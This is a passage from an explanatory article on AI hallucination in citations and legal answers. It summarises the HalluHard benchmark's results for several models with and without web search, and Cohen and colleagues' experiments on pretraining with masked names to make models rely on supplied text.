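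One question contained the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that established a right to same-sex marriage in the United States. Ask Practical Law AI answered as if it were true and added further false information. A tool can also go wrong by relying on a relevant case that another court has since overruled or that comes from the wrong jurisdiction. An ordinary search engine can find a case on the right topic without checking whether it is still good law.

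The tests date from 2024, and the companies have probably changed their products since. But the results show that even a specialist collection of genuine documents didn't eliminate unsupported claims.

### HalluHard

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer general-purpose models in longer conversations. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each answer until the conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

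For the first three subjects, an automated judge extracts claims and searches for the cited sources. It can read whole documents, including PDFs, whereas an older method relied on short search snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, its details are wrong or it doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the test's questions must have answers that don't change.

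Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks whether the packages, imports and functions exist. A single invented function fails the whole answer. The table gives results for the two models tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
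| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, and it helped Opus more. But it raised GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on law and Opus's rate on programming by 2 to 3 percentage points. Increases this small are weak evidence that search does harm in those subjects, but search clearly didn't help there as it did elsewhere.

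A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates don't measure fabrication. The test is also harder than a short quiz question, since the model has to get both the source and its contents right. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source was correct and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

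For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the source itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total gives how often a claim cites a correct source that doesn't support it.

| Model, research questions | Source missing or incorrect | Source correct, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
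| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For GPT-5.2-thinking, it barely reduced unsupported claims with correct references, so nearly all of the improvement came from citing papers that exist. A reader who checks only whether a paper is real would miss most of the remaining errors.

Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. They could find a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, but often not the passage they needed. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, while Opus relied more on encyclopedic sources, which may explain why Opus did better. The difference in the table may therefore reflect the search tools as much as the models.

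This problem is closely related to rarity. A paper's title appears in every bibliography that cites the paper, but a detail from its methods section may appear only in the paper itself. A model can therefore have learned the title well and still have to guess the detail. The obvious remedy is to make the full text available and check each claim against it before showing the answer. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of source documents to help with citation errors. They consider niche facts harder because new ones keep appearing.

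Longer conversations made the problem worse in subjects that require citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. The first answer was now in the context, so the model could copy its own mistake as easily as a fact from a document. In programming, the error rate tended to fall over the conversation, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

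Thinking reduced errors for some models, but not in proportion to the effort. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels. More effort also produced longer answers with more references, which gave the models more chances to make errors.

A separate experiment with 350 short questions provides evidence about the risk of half-familiar names. Some questions asked about artworks by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations, while others used the same wording to ask about invented artworks and papers. Models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models retain enough information about obscure items to encourage a guess, but have none about invented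 ones. The experiment is small, with 50 questions in each category, but it is more direct evidence for this pattern than the earlier comparisons of obscure and popular names.

### Training a model not to remember names

Cohen and colleagues propose making models rely on supplied text by preventing them from learning facts about named things. Before pretraining, a program replaces the names of people, places, organisations and works with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in" might become "PERSON74 was born in". A name gets the same placeholder throughout a document, but the number has no meaning outside that document. The program leaves dates and quantities unchanged.

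A model trained on text with masked names can learn that people are born in places, but not where Obama was born. When someone asks it a question, software masks the names in the question and the supplied passages, then restores them in the answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The two models in each pair trained on the same text, but one version had the names removed. They then fine-tuned the models for each test. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA is the fill-in-the-blank test that Petroni and colleagues used, and FEVER is a fact-checking test.

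| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions, passages from BM25 | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, passages from BM25 | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, passages from BM25 | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The training almost eliminated closed-book recall. With retrieved passages, the model without names did better on all three tests, with relative gains of 26% and 20% on the two sets of questions but only 6% on FEVER. It also abstained more often, for example on 19% of Natural Questions items compared with 11%. F1 rose more when the right passage was missing (from 54.3 to 62.7) than when it was present (from 86.1 to 89.4).

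When search was optional, the model without names searched on 56% of Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. Its rate of unsupported answers was 13.2%, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. Masked training also improved retrieval. A dense retriever built from the model without names found the right passage for 75.4% of these questions, compared with 70.6% for one built from the ordinary model.

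Part of the gain may come from the placeholders rather than from the missing knowledge. A placeholder shows what kind of thing it stands for, so the answer to a "who" question must be one of the few PERSON tokens in the passage. With ordinary names instead of placeholders, the model's score on FEVER fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its results on commonsense questions changed little. But in these tests the model mostly judges a statement or chooses an option, so they don't show whether it could still pick an unmasked name out of a passage as well as it did on Natural Questions.

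Masking also removes information that helps with reading. "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders, so the model has to work out from the passage alone that both refer to the same person. The program also missed an estimated 10–13% of names in the training text. These tended to be rare, though each probably appeared too few times for the model to learn much about it.

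The main drawback of masked training is that the model loses useful knowledge. Without a page, it is no better at giving Einstein's birthday than the notary's. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may do better when retrieval fails completely. They also tried masking only some of the names, and applying masked training to a model that had already been trained on ordinary text.

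| Training | Score with supporting text | Closed-book score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of the names masked | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters masked | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All detected names masked | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary text, then masked text | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The scores with supporting text are lower than the paper's separate results for the same tests imply, but the 5-point gain from full masking is consistent with those results. Masking half the names was a poor trade-off, since it lowered recall by 13 points for a gain of only 1.4. Adding masked training afterwards looks much better, as it produced about three quarters of the full gain while keeping 84% of the closed-book score. However, that model also had extra training, which alone may explain some of its improvement.

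The largest training set in these experiments had 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what commercial models are trained on. It is unknown whether a large assistant trained this way could still write well, interpret an abbreviation or form a good search query. It would also have little basis for rejecting a false page, because it would have as little stored information about Dante as an ordinary model has about the notary.

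For the same reason, masked training may change less for rare facts than for common ones. An ordinary model already has a weak memory of the notary and will usually follow a page about him. Masking could still remove the tendency to fill a gap with something typical, such as an Italian city for an Italian name. Testing this would require comparing the paired models on rare and common facts, including some pages that omit the answer and others that describe a namesake.
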